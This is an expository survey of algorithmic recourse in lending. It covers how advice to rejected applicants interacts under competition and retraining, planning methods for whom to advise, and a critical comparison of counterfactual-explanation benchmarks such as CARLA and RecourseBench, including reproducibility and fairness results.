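Suppose five people apply for two loans and score 0.6, 0.1, −0.3, −0.5 and −1.0. The last is the invented loan applicant. The bank accepts the first two and tells each of the others to reach 0.11, just above the cut-off. All three do, and everyone applies again for next year's two loans, now with scores of 0.6, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.1. The person at 0.6 gets one loan, three people tie for the other, and the person at 0.1, who got a loan the first time, gets none.

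The loan applicant reaches 0.11 by opening a savings account and earning 12.2 more, which takes 1.72 units of effort. If the other two already have accounts, their least demanding plans are to earn 8.2 and 12.2 more, which take 0.82 and 1.22 units. Together the three put in 3.76 units of effort, but two of them gain nothing and the bank still makes two loans.

If the cut-off were fixed at 0.1 and there were enough money for everyone, the same advice would get all three accepted and displace nobody. Each person's result would depend only on their own score, so the single-agent answer would still hold no matter how many people acted.

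The damage also depends on whether people who receive loans apply again. If the first two recipients don't, next year's two loans go to two of the remaining three applicants, unless newcomers outscore them.

### Constraints that protect other people

O'Brien and Kim's formulation adds other people's outcomes to the usual problem as constraints. O'Brien and Kim still choose an action for one person, i, and minimise only that person's cost, so they don't plan everyone's actions jointly. If hⱼ is the outcome that a model predicts for person j, one version is

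minimise costᵢ(a) subject to Σⱼ hⱼ(after a) > Σⱼ hⱼ(before a)

One version measures social welfare as the sum of the predictions. Another requires that no one's prediction gets worse. Neither requires person i to benefit, but a decision-maker can add that condition. Every version needs a causal model of how one person's action affects everyone else.

One test of the idea used 3,294 games from an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment, in which two players each choose to betray the other or stay silent. In one version, both players get 65 points if both stay silent and 35 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 100 and the other gets 10. Single-agent advice made 434 players better off, always by harming the other player and lowering the pair's total points. When the advice also had to leave the other player no worse off, the method made no recommendations. When the only constraint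 was on total welfare, it made 2,860 recommendations, all of which made the advised player worse off.

These counts follow from the payoffs. A player always gains points by betraying but lowers the combined total, so the 434 must be the players who had stayed silent and the 2,860 those who had betrayed. The experiment illustrates a conflict of interest but can't show how often one arises in lending.

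For the five loan applicants, the constraints don't block any of the advice if h measures an applicant's score, because nobody's score falls when someone else earns more. If h measures whether the applicant gets a loan, the bank can't advise anyone, because the number of loans is always two and every new acceptance displaces someone.

### Fifty rounds of applications

*Setting the Right Expectations* simulates 50 rounds of lending, starting with 100 applicants. In each round, the lender accepts the 10 highest scorers, who then leave, and 8 to 12 newcomers arrive. Everyone else gets advice on how to reach the latest cut-off. The researchers measured recourse reliability, the share of people reaching the previous cut-off who were then accepted.

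When people followed the advice exactly or not at all, the cut-off hardly moved, but reliability tended to fall in every setting. Reliability was close to zero when at least about half of the people acted and at least 9 newcomers arrived per round. It falls because more people reach the cut-off than there are places. If half of the 90 people rejected in the first round act, 45 reach the cut-off for 10 places, so at most 22% of them can succeed, even if no newcomer outscores them. The other 35 stay at the same score, and more people join them in the next round.

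When people could overshoot or undershoot their targets, reliability fluctuated widely, and the cut-off fell if there were fewer newcomers than places. The paper's summary links low reliability to harder recourse, but its definitions and explanation imply the opposite. Reliability falls when advice is easy to follow, because more people follow it.

The simulated people had two random features, and the researchers trained the scoring model on random labels. The results show how crowding develops, but not how often real lenders' advice fails.

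### Retraining on everyone who moved

Recourse can also affect other people by changing the model, even when places are unlimited. In *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023) simulated 50 rounds of advice and retraining. In each round, they moved 5% of the people in the unfavourable class to the profiles a generator recommended, labelled them as good applicants, and trained the model further on the changed data.

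The experiments compared five generators: the method of Wachter and colleagues; DiCE; REVISE and CLUE, which both search an autoencoder's codes; and Greedy, which relies on the model's estimates of its own uncertainty. They used four artificial datasets and three real ones, two about credit and one about housing.

Applicants who make only the smallest change needed for approval stop just past the decision boundary. If the bank counts them as good borrowers when it retrains its classifier, the boundary can move towards the people it still rejects, so later applicants need smaller changes. This makes approval easier, whereas competition for places tends to make it harder. As the boundary moves, the bank lends to more people who are likely to default, and it may stop offering recourse because of the losses.

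On artificial data with overlapping classes, the final models classified up to nearly 25% of people differently from the original ones. The F-score, which combines the share of approvals that are correct with the share of good applicants approved, fell by about 5 to 10 percentage points even with REVISE and CLUE, which did best. On data about credit card clients, the average fall was more than 10 points. REVISE and CLUE didn't limit changes to the model on the real datasets, where an autoencoder has more difficulty learning the patterns in people's data.

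The size of these losses depends on labelling everyone who follows the advice as a good applicant. A bank that waited to see who repaid would probably avoid much of the damage.

### Choosing whom to advise and how high they should aim

In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) plans the advice for all rejected applicants together. The scoring model stays fixed, but the cut-off can move because the lender accepts a fixed share of applicants. For each rejected applicant x, a policy sets a target score q(x) and decides whether to give advice (ρ(x) = 1) or not (ρ(x) = 0). Everyone who gets advice makes the cheapest change that reaches their target, within a common budget. The lender then ranks everyone again, including those it accepted the first time, and settles ties at the new cut-off by lottery.

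Validity, V, is the share of initially rejected people whom the lender accepts in this second ranking. Expected cost, C, is the average effort over the same people. It counts zero for those who got no advice and the full cost for those who acted and failed. The policy minimises

C − λV

where λ is the amount of effort that one acceptance is worth. The table applies these definitions to the five applicants, leaving out the budget.

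| Who gets advice | Target | V | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 | 0 |
| The person at −0.3 | 0.11 | 1/3 | 0.27 |
| All three | 0.11 | 1/3 | 1.25 |
| The people at −0.3 and −0.5 | 0.61 | 2/3 | 1.35 |

Advising all three gets no more of them accepted than advising one. If an acceptance is worth less than 0.82 units of effort, the best of these options is to advise nobody. If it is worth between 0.82 and 3.2 units, the best option is to advise only the person at −0.3. Above 3.2, the best option is to help two people overtake both current borrowers. The loan applicant gets no advice in any of these cases.

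The bank makes two loans in every row, so each acceptance the policy adds means someone else loses a loan. The objective does not count that loss, although Jabbari acknowledges it.

Acceptance jumps from no to yes at the cut-off, so Jabbari smooths the jump during training, as FOCUS does with the splits in a tree. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the highest score each rejected person can reach within the budget. Anyone who can't reach the original cut-off gets no advice.
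2. Use one function of a person's features to set their target, and another to set a weight between 0 and 1 for advising them.
3. Compute everyone's cheapest change, then find the cut-off at which the smoothed acceptances add up to the number of places.
4. Adjust both functions to lower C − λV, taking into account how the adjustment moves the cut-off. Repeat steps 2 to 4.
5. After 500 rounds, advise everyone whose weight is at least one half.

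Step 4 uses the implicit function theorem to calculate how the cut-off responds to a change in the targets, without another search. Suppose a small rise in the targets adds 0.3 expected acceptances at the current cut-off, and each 0.01 added to the cut-off removes 0.15. The cut-off then has to rise by 0.02 to keep expected acceptances the same.

Jabbari tested the algorithm on four real and two artificial datasets, usually with places for 40% of people. With that many places, validity (V) can't exceed two thirds, and reaching that limit would mean displacing everyone the lender first accepted. Telling everyone to reach the original cut-off required effort from them but barely raised validity above its level without advice, because people who stop exactly at the old cut-off don't outrank anyone the lender has already accepted.

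A single higher target for everyone worked well at low and medium validity. Personal targets reached the highest validity, but at a higher cost. On one set of income data, raising the budget from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the validity of the algorithm that sets personal targets from 9.6% to 51.4%, and its average cost from 0.05 to 1.11. The single target achieved about the same validity at a cost of 0.61, a little over half as much. The algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

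Choosing whom to advise had a clearer benefit. On one artificial dataset, Jabbari kept the learned targets but advised everyone who could reach them. The average cost rose from 0.148 to 0.223, while validity rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%. Effort spent on failed attempts more than doubled.

### Advice that lasts for several rounds

Jabbari's method plans for a single round, but people need different amounts of time to act. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* describes a method meant to keep advice valid for a set number of rounds. One part of the method learns by trial and error which target score to give everyone, and the other learns how to reach a given score through the features that people find easiest to change.

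The researchers trained the method in a simulation with 9 places and 10 newcomers per round. People could fail to make a change, wait before reapplying, or give up. They were more likely to give up after repeated rejections and when the target was far away. The reward combined reliability with feasibility, the share of people with current advice who reapplied after completing it. Without feasibility in the reward, the method could achieve perfect reliability by setting targets that almost nobody could reach.

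The researchers also ran a version with applicants modelled on the German credit data. The figures in the last two rows of the table are products of the researchers' averages, so they are approximate.

| | Latest cut-off as target | Learned target, smallest change | Learned target and changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the advice and reapplied | 78% | 36% | 40% |
| Accepted, among those who completed it | 43% | 90% | 89% |
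| Completed it and got accepted | 34% | 32% | 36% |
| Completed it and got rejected | 44% | 4% | 4% |

The learned targets hardly changed how many people succeeded, because they didn't add any places. They greatly reduced the number who completed the advice and were still rejected. But the 60% who didn't complete the advice under the full method include people who tried and fell short, and reliability doesn't measure their wasted effort.

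Advice that stays valid for longer has to set harder targets, so fewer people complete it. In the main simulation, with reliability held at about 95%, 71% of people completed advice that was valid for one round, and 45% completed advice that was valid for five. When targets were instead set a fixed margin above the latest cut-off, the figures were 57% and 36%. A learned target can do better because it is sometimes lower than the latest cut-off. In one run, the method set a target of 0.60 after a cut-off of 0.63, and everyone who reached that target got in.

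The advice is "durable" only on average, since about one in twenty people who followed it fully were still rejected. All of these results also depend on the researchers' equations for when people fail or give up. A lender that trained the method on real applicants would give them poor advice during training.

### Sending people to different places

Some crowding arises because people with similar profiles get similar advice. *Collective Counterfactual Explanations via Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi, 2024) spreads people across a band of approved profiles near the decision boundary, in the same proportions as the people already there, and matches people to profiles at the lowest total cost. If 30% of the people in the band earn 50 and 70% earn 60, the plan sends 30% of rejected applicants to the first income and 70% to the second. This prevents crowding at one profile, but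 it doesn't limit how many people seek approval, so three people could still be competing for two loans.

With several lenders, a planner can also send applicants to different banks. Khotanlou and colleagues calculate what each applicant would have to do to qualify with each lender, then assign applicants without exceeding any lender's capacity. Suppose there are two applicants and two banks with one loan each. Either applicant could qualify at the first bank with 1 unit of effort, but at the second bank one would need 1.5 units and the other 3. Sending the applicant who needs 1.5 to the second bank gives a total effort of 2.5 instead of 4.

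They tested this with 200 applicants and 15 simulated lenders on each of two real datasets. Their measure of welfare falls exponentially as a person's cost rises. When each lender kept its original number of places, the best assignment achieved 83% to 84% of the welfare possible if everyone could use their cheapest lender. Moving places between lenders raised this to 100%, and a version that penalised such moves reached 93% to 95%. But there were as many places as applicants, so these tests leave out the shortage that the five loan applicants faced. The plan also needs someone who knows every applicant's costs at every lender and can tell competing banks how many loans to make.

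### Who pays for each remedy

Advising fewer people prevents wasted effort but disadvantages those who get no advice. A lender needs to know what each person could achieve, how much effort it would take, and how many would act. For New York City's high school match, *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) describes a way to cap how many students are steered towards each programme so that acceptance rates hold. The algorithm starts with the highest useful caps and lowers each to the largest number that keeps the programme from becoming too crowded.

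Choosing who gets advice can also widen gaps between groups. On the Adult income data, Jabbari's policy advised 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women, and the gain in validity was about twice as large for men. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments*, find a related effect when everyone has recourse, in which the people selected first set both the standard and the direction in which others try to improve, and this amplifies the initial differences. A lender that withholds advice would still have to give any reasons the law requires, and people could use those to make their own plans.

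Staggered advice makes people wait instead of excluding them. If accepted people leave, the bank can advise the person at −0.3 this year, the person at −0.5 next year and the loan applicant the year after. It must forecast the number of newcomers to know how many places will be left. If accepted people keep competing, each newly advised person may displace the last one. None of these experiments compares staggering with advising everyone at once. Altmeyer and colleagues moved only 5% of the unfavourable class per round, but the model still changed within a few rounds, and the changes kept growing.

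A margin makes everyone who follows the advice work harder without increasing the number of loans. If all three rejected applicants aim for 0.61 instead of 0.11, they spend 6.76 units of effort between them, the two available loans go to two of them, and the third gets nothing. Each one's chance of success doubles from one in three to two in three, but only because they now displace the person at 0.6 as well. Everyone who reaches the target can get a loan only if enough others give up or can't reach it, and those who drop out are likely to be the people with the least time and money. To set the margin well, a lender has to predict how many will drop out.

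Margins are better justified when the problem is retraining. Altmeyer and colleagues found that aiming further past the boundary, or towards the average approved profile, made the model change less on artificial data, though the results on real data were weaker. They argue that everyone involved should share the burden that recourse places on others, but these fixes put it on the applicant, who has to make a larger change.

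Stating a probability of success leaves the risk with applicants but lets them decide whether to take it. *Setting the Right Expectations* proposes this without testing it. To estimate the probability, a lender would need to measure how many newcomers arrive, how many people reapply and how much they improve. But announcing the probability can change it. If all three rejected applicants aim for 0.11, each has a 33% chance. If hearing that figure deters each of them with probability one half, someone who still goes ahead has a 58% chance. The lender therefore has to predict how people will respond to the figure before it can state an accurate one.

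The lender can take on the burden itself by making more loans. To keep its promise to all three people without denying a loan to anyone who would otherwise have received one, the bank would have to make five loans instead of two.

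## The generators compared on the same data: RecourseBench

A lender has to choose a generator before it can advise anyone, and most published scores come from the people who invented the methods. According to *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), such studies differ in their data splits, feature encoding, limits on actions, classifiers and metric definitions. Any of these can change which method looks best.

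Datasets with the same name can differ between studies. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021), in *CARLA*, describe the Give Me Some Credit data as 150,000 borrowers, 93% of whom avoided financial distress. Furman and colleagues use a version with 16,714 borrowers, split evenly between the two outcomes. Classifiers trained on these two versions will have different decision boundaries, so the same borrower may need a different change under each.

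How categorical features are encoded affects the distances. Suppose someone changes occupation. If each occupation has its own yes-or-no column, one column falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1, so the change counts as two features and an L2 distance of 1.41. If the software only separates the most common occupation from all the others, the same change counts as one feature and a distance of 1, or as no change if neither occupation is the most common one.

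Loose action sets make generators look more successful. In the FICO audit by Kothari and colleagues, 22.2% of the people rejected by logistic regression had no recourse. Yet the software of Ustun and colleagues seemed to offer recourse to about 99% of those rejected when it enforced only whole numbers and one-way changes. With boosted trees, 77.7% of rejected people had recourse. DiCE returned an action for 57.3% of rejected people, but 42.1% of all those rejected got an impossible one, so only 15.2% received advice they could follow.

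### CARLA, the earlier test bed

CARLA runs 11 methods on three datasets, with a logistic regression and a neural network for each. It measures how large a change each method proposes and how often the method succeeds. It also counts changes to immutable features and changes that a person could reverse without losing the approval. No method did best on every measure.

Two methods in the same table could have been tested on different classifiers. DiCE needs two columns for each yes-or-no feature and FACE needs one, so Pawelczyk and colleagues trained separate classifiers with the same settings.

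Some results also suggest faulty implementations. Integer programming is exact for linear classifiers, but in CARLA it succeeded for only 52% of people on the Adult income data, 39% on Give Me Some Credit and nobody on the reoffending data. Its cheapest action often failed to flip the decision, so CARLA generated 150 actions per person and searched them for one that worked. A solver with the right weights and threshold wouldn't return an action that fails. Growing Spheres averaged 3.9 unnecessary changes on the Adult data with logistic regression, although its last step should remove them.

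### Twenty-seven methods in six families

*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) tests 27 methods on the same data and checks whether each one reproduces the results in its original paper.

| Family | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 8 | Wachter and colleagues' search, DiCE, ROAR, PROBE |
| Constraints and logic | 6 | Feature tweaking |
| Learned codes | 6 | REVISE, C-CHVAE |
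| Local approximation of the model | 3 | LARR, the forecast-based method of Kayastha and colleagues |
| Search by queries alone | 2 | Growing Spheres, COLS |
| Search among recorded cases | 2 | FACE |

The collection leaves out the integer program of Ustun and colleagues, the exact solvers MACE and OCEAN, and every causal method. It therefore can't show how far the approximate methods' costs are above the minimum.

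The four main datasets cover income, reoffending, credit and Boston housing, and have 7 to 51 columns after encoding. Ahmed and colleagues cite Give Me Some Credit as the source of the credit data, but their version has a column for sex, which that dataset doesn't. They train a linear model, a neural network, a random forest and a Bayesian network, which averages the predictions of up to 20 versions of itself. They run each test on at most 50 rejected people and, where possible, keep each method's settings from its original paper or code.

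RecourseBench declares sex and age immutable in the income and credit data, and race, sex and age group immutable in the reoffending data, but it doesn't report how often each method changes these features. On the reoffending data, ROAR changed an average of 7.000 of the 7 columns, so every recommendation altered race and sex. Ahmed and colleagues describe this as changing every feature the person can change, which contradicts their list of immutable features.

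Many of these changes are tiny. Under the linear model, ClaPROAR, a variant of gradient search meant to limit later changes to the model, altered all 51 columns of the income data with an L2 distance of only 0.164, or about 0.02 per column if spread evenly. Nobody can change occupation by 0.02, and a real change of occupation has an L2 distance of 1.41. The distance score therefore favors methods that make fractional changes no person could carry out.

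### Which published results came back

Ahmed and colleagues sort the methods by whether they could use the original code and data. For 18 of the 27 they had both, for two they had the data but wrote new code, and for seven they had to change both. They then list each paper's claims and count a reproduced figure as a match if it is within 15% of the published one.

Only 15 methods had numbers to compare, and 517 of the 725 comparisons (71%) matched. The table lists the three methods whose experimental claims all held up, followed by the recourse methods described earlier and the other methods with the weakest results.

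| Method | Aim | Figures that matched | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFVAE | Obey causal limits | 32 of 32 | – |
| APAS | Survive model changes | 57 of 58 | Features changed, on one dataset |
| ProPlace | Survive model changes, stay realistic | 18 of 20 | Cost, on two datasets |
| COLS | Suit unknown preferences | 59 of 70 | Diversity and cost measures |
| PROBE | Tolerate inexact changes | 26 of 36 | Costs for neural networks |
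| ROAR | Survive retraining | 36 of 72 | Cost |
| SNS | Survive model changes | 17 of 36 | Published values of zero |
| DiverseDist | Offer varied options | 57 of 132 | Distances and times |
| CFRL | Generate without a new search | 3 of 7 | Sparsity and realism |
| Growing Spheres | Change few features | 1 of 4 | Features changed |

RecourseBench mostly reproduced ROAR's reported validity but often could not reproduce its reported costs, so ROAR's reported success after retraining is more dependable than its cost figures. For Growing Spheres, RecourseBench could not reproduce the number of features changed, which had also looked wrong in CARLA.

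A mismatch doesn't always mean a wrong claim. Besides the 15% rule, Ahmed and colleagues use a measure of relative spread:

CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × s / |m|

where n is the number of results, m their mean and s their standard deviation. APAS's one mismatch, 0.093 in the paper and 0.068 in the rerun, gives 0.247. If one of two results is zero, the formula gives 1.59 however small the other is, so an average over many figures can look poor because of a few negligible differences.

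For the remaining 12 methods, "partially verified" often means that the idea worked on a small made-up problem. Ahmed and colleagues checked feature tweaking on three invented cases because the original advertising data are private. They also confirmed that FACE finds paths through an artificial graph. Such tests show that the code does roughly what its inventors described, but they don't verify the published numbers.

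### Validity, distance and time

The table shows the results on the credit data, with validity for both the linear model and the neural network and the other measures for the network only. "Distance from data" is the average distance between a recommended profile and its nearest neighbours in the training data, so a lower value means a more plausible profile.

| Method | Valid, linear | Valid, network | L2 distance | Columns changed, of 20 | Distance from data | Time for 50 people |
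|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 100% | 70% | 0.17 | 7.9 | 0.21 | 38 s |
| DiCE | 100% | 100% | 1.08 | 7.8 | 0.32 | 349 s |
| ROAR | 100% | 100% | 1.58 | 20.0 | 1.24 | 61 s |
| PROBE | 100% | 50% | 0.14 | 9.0 | 0.22 | 764 s |
| LARR | 100% | 78% | 1.37 | 10.5 | 0.10 | 1.5 s |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 100% | 1.80 | 4.2 | 1.23 | 5.6 s |
| COLS | 100% | 100% | 0.52 | 2.9 | 0.36 | 116 s |
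| FACE | 86% | 90% | 0.47 | 6.4 | 0.15 | 1.2 s |
| REVISE | 94% | 58% | 0.31 | 9.0 | 0.24 | 3.9 s |
| C-CHVAE | 100% | 100% | 2.11 | 11.9 | 0.90 | 0.8 s |
| CFVAE | 100% | 100% | 2.00 | 11.9 | 0.04 | 0.7 s |
| CoGS | 100% | 98% | 0.42 | 1.3 | 0.39 | 1.5 s |

CFVAE and CoGS show the trade-off between plausibility and effort most clearly. CFVAE's profiles lie ten times closer to real people than CoGS's do, but they change nine times as many columns and require a move almost five times as large in L2 distance.

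Asking for variety also makes the suggested changes larger. On German credit data with the neural network, DiCE's five options for each person were 1.07 apart on average, compared with 0.26 for DiverseDist. They were also farther from the person's present profile, at 1.10 compared with 0.23.

Neural networks caused many of the failures. On the income data, PROBE worked for everyone under the linear model but for only 26% under the network, compared with at least 99% for networks in the original PROBE paper. On the reoffending data, LARR fell from 100% under the linear model to zero under the network. But on the German credit data LARR did best, and all its recommendations for the neural network still worked under a model trained on the corrected data, compared with 68% for ROAR and 34% for PROBE. A lender that tested PROBE or LARR on only one dataset could easily misjudge it.

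DiCE took about 7 seconds per applicant on the credit data and PROBE about 15, which most people would accept for advice about a loan. Ahmed and colleagues warn that both are too slow for a website that answers applicants immediately, but the times they report are totals for up to 50 people. Feature tweaking was much slower. On a forest of 100 trees with no depth limit, it took more than 11 hours for the credit applicants, or nearly 14 minutes each if there were 50.

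The results are less stable than Ahmed and colleagues suggest. They repeated the reoffending tests with four random samples of people and found "only minor variance". But CFVAE's validity for the neural network averaged 77% across those samples, with a standard deviation of 3 points, compared with 38% in the main results. DiCE's average distance under the linear model was 1.25 in the repeated tests and 0.35 in the main ones. Gaps that large probably come from something other than which people were sampled, such as different settings.

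Results also differ between benchmarks. On the income data with a neural network, REVISE succeeded for everyone in CARLA but for 36% of people in RecourseBench. Furman and colleagues, who compare 14 methods on up to 18 datasets, rank C-CHVAE among the most plausible. On RecourseBench's credit data, however, C-CHVAE's profiles were over four times as far from real people as those of plain gradient search.

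Part of that disagreement comes from the metrics. Furman and colleagues estimate how common a profile is among people with the desired decision, while RecourseBench measures the distance to the nearest records. RecourseBench calls this distance yNN, but CARLA uses that name for the share of the five nearest people who get the same decision as the profile, where higher is better. A profile far from everyone can therefore get a perfect score in CARLA if its five nearest neighbours are all approved, and a very bad one in RecourseBench.

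### How failing can lower the average cost

Many researchers, like Kavouras and colleagues with their group actions, average cost only over the people for whom a method succeeds. *FlowCF* (2026) makes this explicit in its formulas, which divide the number of successes by the number of people tested, but divide the total distance by the number of successes. A method that fails on the hardest cases therefore gets a lower average.

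Suppose a classifier rejects five people. An exact generator finds the smallest change that would flip each decision, while a weaker one finds changes 20% larger than necessary for three of them and finds none for the two hardest cases.

| Person | Exact generator | Weaker generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4.0 | Fails |
| 5 | 6.0 | Fails |
| Average over successes | 2.6 | 1.2 |

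The weaker generator's average is less than half the exact generator's, although it gave nobody a better plan. Among the three people whom both methods helped, the exact generator averages 1.0 and the weaker one 1.2. This comparison leaves out the two people the weaker generator failed to help, so it has to appear next to the success rates. We can also report how many people get a working plan within a given budget. With a budget of 2, each method helps three people, and with a budget of 6, the exact one helps all five.

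RecourseBench shows signs of this effect. Its tables leave the distance blank when a method never succeeds, which suggests that the average distances include only successes. On the reoffending data with a neural network, Wachter and colleagues' search had the smallest distance of any method, 0.070, but it worked for only 74% of people. Among methods that worked for everyone, the smallest distance was 0.191. In the repeated tests, the same search worked for 87.5% of people, and its average distance rose to 0.119. Furman and colleagues found a more extreme case in AReS. When its rules worked, they required smaller changes than those of its competitors, but they worked for only 17% of people on the income data.

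### Equal approval rates without equal effort

An average over everyone can also hide a difference between groups. Ustun and colleagues had already found that men and women with similar predicted risks could need different amounts of effort to change a decision. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested whether making a model's decisions fairer also makes that effort more equal.

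RecourseBench used five datasets on credit and income. It compared men with women, or older with younger people, in four of them, and people with long and short credit histories in the fifth, FICO. It trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted tree model on each dataset, and ran three generators. What-If copies the nearest approved person. NICE starts from a similar real case and tries to change as few features as possible. MOC produces a list of options with different trade-offs, and RecourseBench used the one closest to the person. With up to 50 rejected people per group, this gave 3,357 recommendations.

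Their measure of unfair burden is

burden = max(0, average for the disadvantaged group − average for the other group)

They calculated it for the distance, the number of features changed and the margin by which the new profile passes the threshold. They also tried three ways of adjusting the training data to make decisions fairer: giving some people more weight, evening out group sizes, and resampling people near the decision boundary.

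Making decisions fairer didn't reliably equalize the effort needed to change them. In the Taiwanese credit data, reweighting raised women's approval rate relative to men's from 57% to 78% under logistic regression. But across all the tests, it increased the average burden in distance from 0.0076 to 0.0121. The distance is the average change across all features, each scaled from 0 to 1, so with 20 features the burden grew from about 15% to 24% of one feature's full range.

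Cavus and Yardimci recommend resampling near the boundary because it lowered the burden while making approval rates more equal. But the reductions they report are in the number of features and the margin, where the differences between the adjustments weren't statistically significant. On the income data, resampling also created a new imbalance. Among people who deserved a favourable decision, women became 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely as men to get one, well above the study's limit of 1.25. The ratio had been above 0.9 before resampling.

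The choice of generator mattered more than the choice of model. The three kinds of model didn't differ significantly on any measure, although the difference in distance came close. The generators differed significantly in distance and margin. What-If put the largest extra burden on disadvantaged groups, and MOC put almost none. Cavus and Yardimci's explanation is that What-If can only copy people already in the data, where few approved people may be similar to someone from a small group, while MOC can create new profiles.

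MOC's advantage may be partly an effect of the measure. If one generator requires half as much change from everyone as another, the gap between groups is half as large, even if the ratio is the same. The measure also counts any gap that favours the disadvantaged group as zero, so random variation counts as unfairness. If two samples give gaps of +0.02 and −0.02, the true difference may be zero, but the average burden is 0.01. This matters most for the German credit data, which had only 14 rejected people in one group and 22 in the other.

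An auditor checking whether a lender treats groups equally therefore has to name the generator as well as the model. The lender could change the audit's result by switching generators, even if its lending decisions stayed the same.

### The generators side by side

Karimi and colleagues compare more than 50 papers in an overview and warn readers against using it as a ranking. The following table, which covers the main generators that produce recommendations for one person at a time, is not a ranking either.

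| Generator | Access to the model | Search | What counts as cost | What limits the actions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | Gradients | Gradient descent with restarts | L1 distance scaled by spread | Fixed features and ranges, if the user adds them | None |
| Ustun and colleagues | Linear weights | Integer programming | Percentile shifts, or any cost computed in advance | Lists of allowed changes and linking rules | Optimal on its grid, or proof that nothing works |
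| MACE | Complete model | Repeated yes-or-no problems | Mix of distances | Logical rules | Within a set tolerance of the optimum |
| OCEAN, CPCF | All trees | Integer or constraint programming | Distance | Rules on features | Optimal |
| Feature tweaking | All trees | One tree at a time | Distance | None built in | Optimal only for a single tree |
| Growing Spheres | Decisions | Random samples at growing distance | Distance, then features changed | Fixed features | None |
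| MOC | Predictions | Genetic algorithm | Four separate objectives | Fixed features and ranges | None |
| FACE | Predictions | Shortest path through real people | Length, weighted by how rare the profiles are | Forbidden steps | Shortest path in its own graph |
| REVISE | Gradients | Gradient descent on codes | Distance between profiles | What the decoder can produce | None |
| C-CHVAE | Decisions | Random samples of codes | Distance between codes | The decoder and fixed features | None |
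| GenRe | Predictions | Trained on matched pairs | Distance within the pairs | Patterns among accepted people | None |
| Causal recourse (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera) | Complete model and causal equations | Adapted version of MACE | Direct changes only | Feasible interventions | Near-optimal if the equations are right |
| DiCE | Gradients | Gradient descent on several profiles at once | Distance, minus a reward for variety | Fixed features and ranges | None |
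| COLS | Decisions | Small changes to a set of options | Expected lowest cost over sampled preferences | Fixed features | The set never gets worse during the search |
| PEAR | Predictions | New search after each answer | Costs inferred from the person's choices | Available actions | None |
| ROAR | Gradients | Gradient descent against the worst model | L1 distance | Fixed features | A loose limit on the added cost |
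| PROBE | Gradients | Gradient descent until the risk is low enough | L1 distance | Fixed features | An estimated failure rate |
| Naggita and colleagues | Linear weights | Integer programming | Price of whole actions | A list of actions | Optimal within the list |
| FastAR | Predictions, with many training queries | Trial and error before use | Cost of each step | Rules for how features change | None |

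DiCE, REVISE, ROAR and PROBE all build on the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues, so recourse may still exist when one of them fails to find it. The exact solvers all need access to the model's internals, which a lender has but an outside adviser usually doesn't.

The generators differ most in how they define the effort a change requires, and no benchmark can settle which definition is right. RecourseBench scores every method by L2 distance, so a method designed around a different definition can score worse even when it works as intended. COLS, for example, scores worse whenever it picks a longer route that more people would find easy. A causal method would also score worse if a raise reduced the applicant's debt, because the distance would include the repayment, which the method treats as taking no extra effort.
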